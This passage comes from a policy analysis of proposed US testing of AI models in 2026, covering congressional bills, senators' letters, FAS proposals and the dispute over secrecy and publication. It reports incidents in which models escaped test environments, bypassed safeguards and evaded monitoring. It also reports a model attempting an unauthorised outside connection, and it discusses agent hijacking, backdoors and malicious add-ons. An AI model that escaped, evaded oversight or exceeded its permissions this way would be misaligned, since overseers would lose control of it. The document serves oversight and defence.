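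Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new money. It also argues that a duty to supply information, with penalties for refusing, amounts to regulation, even though the bill does not let the department regulate AI systems directly. That seems right, though supporters would presumably reply that the bill is meant to regulate in this way.

Hawley and Blumenthal's AI bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A long bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, still in draft, contains a similar evaluation programme with an "obligation to participate" and penalties.

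Other bills are less demanding or less specific. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bipartisan House bill from July would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was then a discussion draft. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

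None of these bills has become law. Any that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules.

### The Cantwell–Rounds letter

On 13 October 2026, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House task force on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their warning that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards,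 evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things.

The senators want CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test advanced models for hacking skill, biological and chemical threats, and threats to critical infrastructure. The tests would also cover whether models escape their test environments or break rules on their own. Universities, independent research organisations and qualified companies would test models too. CAISSI would write standards for models and for the places where developers train and test them, and would get a larger budget and more specialists to do it.

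A week earlier, Cantwell had published principles for AI legislation that also gave the government a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In a further letter of 17 November (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), the senators asked for NIST to develop evaluation methods and standards for AI tools that defend networks. The letters are not binding, but the administration could do much of what they suggest without a new law if it found the money.

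### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, has published two proposals, each aimed at a different conflict of interest.

The NSA helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the standing to catch the agency's mistakes. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for government sponsors and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment. NIST would publish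 the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", so that a hospital or utility could tell whether it qualifies for early access to a model.

The other proposal concerns auditors that developers choose. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Companies that opt in would pay fees to support the system. This clearinghouse is unrelated to the one that Executive Order 14409 created for software flaws.

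The table compares these proposals with the present system.

| Proposal | Who tests | Access | Required? | Vulnerabilities covered | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | NSA and other agencies | Models that developers submit, for up to 30 days before release to partners | No | Hacking skill | The order itself, but not the threshold or the framework |
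| CAISI's request for information | Left open | Left open | No | Hijacking, poisoning, backdoors and uninstructed harm, but not misuse for cyberattacks | The replies |
| FDD's reply | Agencies' penetration testers, with a shared federal service | The agency's own agent, tools and settings | Yes, before an agency authorises an agent and after significant changes | Hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and spread between agents | Case studies for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks |
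| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Potentially code, weights and training data | Yes, with fines | Dangerous behaviour in the most powerful models | Yearly recommendations to Congress |
| Cantwell–Rounds letter | CAISSI, Energy Department, laboratories and outside testers | Advanced models at federal test sites | Left open | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, escapes and rule-breaking | Standards |
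| FAS research centres | Federally funded centres, with agencies deciding | Models that developers submit | No | Hacking skill | Criteria for trusted partners |
| FAS clearinghouse | Accredited auditors whom the clearinghouse assigns | Models before deployment | Fees are opt-in | Depends on the standards for auditors | Standards for accreditation |

### Voluntary or required testing

The administration argues for voluntary testing on the grounds of speed and cooperation. AI companies release models every few months, and Congress may take years to decide which models a law should cover. A voluntary agreement is easier to revise than a law. NIST (2026) describes the May 2026 agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI and as a way to encourage voluntary product improvements.

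Cooperation has also given testers deep access, including to developers' own lists of known weaknesses. A law could compel a company to hand over a file, but it would be harder to make engineers explain where they think the product is weakest. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, though no law required it to. A developer that expected a fine or a ban might involve its lawyers first and say as little as possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that even the voluntary process may expose companies to probing questions about training data and red-teaming results.

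This arrangement is weak because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay away, and testing other developers' models reveals nothing about its own. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and that his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

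The Research Service also says that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Making testing mandatory would not close either gap. Even if Congress required every developer to take the same classified hacking test within the same 30 days, nobody would have to look for backdoors or test resistance to hijacking.

Money is another difficulty. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would pay for 40 evaluations at $250,000 each, with nothing left for writing standards. If a law required a test before release but did not fund more testers, developers would face long delays or the tests would be superficial. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has this problem because it would give the Energy Department a large new duty without new funds. Obernolte's bill would authorise money for CAISI,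 though Congress would still have to appropriate it separately.

Some Republicans argue that the government should first enforce existing laws. Unauthorised access to computers is already a crime, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting cybercrime that uses AI. Prosecution is a good response to criminals who deliberately use AI agents. It does much less about an agent that breaks into a company's systems without being told to, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent. Prosecution also doesn't help an agency find out, before it buys an AI help desk, whether a stranger can take it over.

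Requiring tests by law looks most worthwhile for closed models whose developers refuse to cooperate, because anyone can test a model with downloadable weights without the developer's consent. For the systems that agencies buy, the government can require tests as a customer, as FDD proposes. This would not conflict with the order's ban on mandatory licensing, since a developer that refused the tests could still sell to other customers. Agencies would then have evidence about the systems they buy, such as a help desk, but the tests would not protect the public from models that the government never buys.

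### What the government restricted in June 2026

The dispute about secrecy sharpened on 9 June 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI was still to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

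CAISI's work still appeared after this. In July, NIST published CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and CAISI also published its assessment of GLM-5.2. Guidance on methods continued too, including the October practices on control incidents and November's draft on measuring uplift. The Associated Press claim of 8 November, carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

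But both July assessments concern Chinese models, and they may have left things out. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had asked for such evaluations. He cited the Kimi K3 assessment and asked why the government had blocked reports.

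The evidence fits a restriction on reports about particular models, with an exception for some security findings about Chinese models. It is also possible that officials eased the pause in July. The people asking about the instruction had to rely on press reports, so its exact wording and duration are uncertain. The Commerce Department has also removed a web page describing its testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

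### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

A federal report that printed a working attack would help attackers target products whose developers had not yet heard of the problem, because the same text can hijack several companies' models. Even a fairly general description of a flaw may be enough for an attacker with a good model to build a working attack. Published test questions lose their value once developers train on them, and developers would probably share less with a tester that published everything it saw.

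A secret test can also be wrong without anyone outside noticing, because outsiders can raise problems only when they can see how the tester reached a result. Even careful testers make scoring mistakes, as ExploitBench's developers did at first. The headline ratio in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation meant little without the underlying rates.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in June that buyers need test results too. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026), he said that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models and that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He also supported a role for the NSA, so his position allows for both classified and public work.

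Secrecy creates its own security risk because a classified archive of unrepaired weaknesses can leak, unlike a public summary. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details about models and threats in one place.

Testers can avoid most of the conflict by publishing their results without the attacks themselves. They can withhold the attack texts, the test questions and any flaw that a developer has not yet repaired. They can publish the kinds of attack they tried, the number of attempts, the success rate, the access they had, and later whether the developer fixed the problem. Attackers can learn from published success rates which product is easiest to attack, but so can buyers, and the developer has a reason to improve. The Gray Swan contest's organisers handled their results in much the same way.

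None of this justifies secrecy about the voluntary framework itself. According to The Information, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents.

### Whom the testers answer to

CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has become more involved with it. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently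 been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of the change think it could give a tiny office more influence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because CAISSI may now struggle to persuade the NSA or a large company to take its findings seriously. It has had no permanent director since July, when Chris Fall resigned after three months, and the head of NIST is filling in. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems.

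Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed an American company. Neither report shows that anyone has altered a result. The concern is still reasonable, because Cairncross reportedly helped order the pause in June and would now supervise some of the people whose reports it affected.

The FAS proposals only partly solve this. The research centres take no money from AI developers, so they have little reason to please developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of the centres, so they would be better at catching an honest mistake by the NSA than at resisting pressure from the government. Auditors under the proposed clearinghouse would not have to compete for a developer's favour, but their independence would depend on who ran the clearinghouse. FAS expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence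 of federal agencies.

The Cantwell–Rounds approach of using many testers offers some protection because several institutions are harder to silence than one, but it works only if the testers are allowed to publish. METR, for example, is independent of the government, but its nondisclosure agreements still limit what it can tell anyone.

### Models or whole systems

Testing models is efficient because thousands of help desks may run on the same model, and a federal centre that tests it once can warn all of them. Some weaknesses are in the model itself, so a tester who finds a backdoor before release can save every customer from having to look for it. Testing each finished product separately would cost far more and would still miss some of the changes customers later make to their settings.

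But an agent's security depends on more than its model. Chen and colleagues found that the agent software around a model also affects how easily an attacker can hijack it, and ordinary bugs can make a hijacking much worse, as they did in ChatGPT Agent. Attackers can also use add-ons. FDD cites a security company's search of ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, which found that 824 of about 10,700 were malicious. An agency could choose the most secure model available and still lose its records through an add-on that the model's testers never saw.

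Some behaviour is easiest to notice by monitoring the system around the model. Cantwell and Rounds' November letter describes a test in which researchers at the company Cohere saw a Qwen model try to connect to a server in China without permission. The senators acknowledge that this does not establish deliberate malice. Network monitoring could reveal the connection attempt, which a tester who scored only the model's answers would probably have missed.

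Federal testing currently measures the wrong thing for a help desk. Executive Order 14409 requires testing for hacking skill, and the FAS plan for research centres would check those measurements more carefully but would not add tests for hijacking or backdoors. The Cantwell–Rounds letter goes further by proposing tests for escapes and rule-breaking, which address harm that nobody told the AI to cause. Those tests might have caught the behaviour behind the summer's break-ins if the test environment had been realistic enough.

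The Hawley–Blumenthal bill offers the best access for finding planted defects, since testers could ask for both the weights and the training data, which few customers ever see. Even with that access, a scan that finds nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no planted defects. The bill also focuses on the most powerful models, while a help desk might well run on a small one.

FDD's penetration tests are the most likely to find hijacking, because they attack the agent with its real tools, permissions and add-ons, but they are poor at finding backdoors. FDD would also require vendors to supply an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and outside components in a product. That would help an agency avoid suppliers it distrusts, but it would not reveal a backdoor that the vendor missed or left off the list.

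A sensible division of work would have a federal centre look for backdoors and other weaknesses in widely used models, and have agencies test their own agents for hijacking. Keeping the tests up to date would be expensive. If a vendor makes a significant change every month, FDD's rule would require 12 rounds of penetration tests a year for one help desk. Agencies could automate the routine attacks and save human testers for larger changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are significant, and the vendor may not announce every change.
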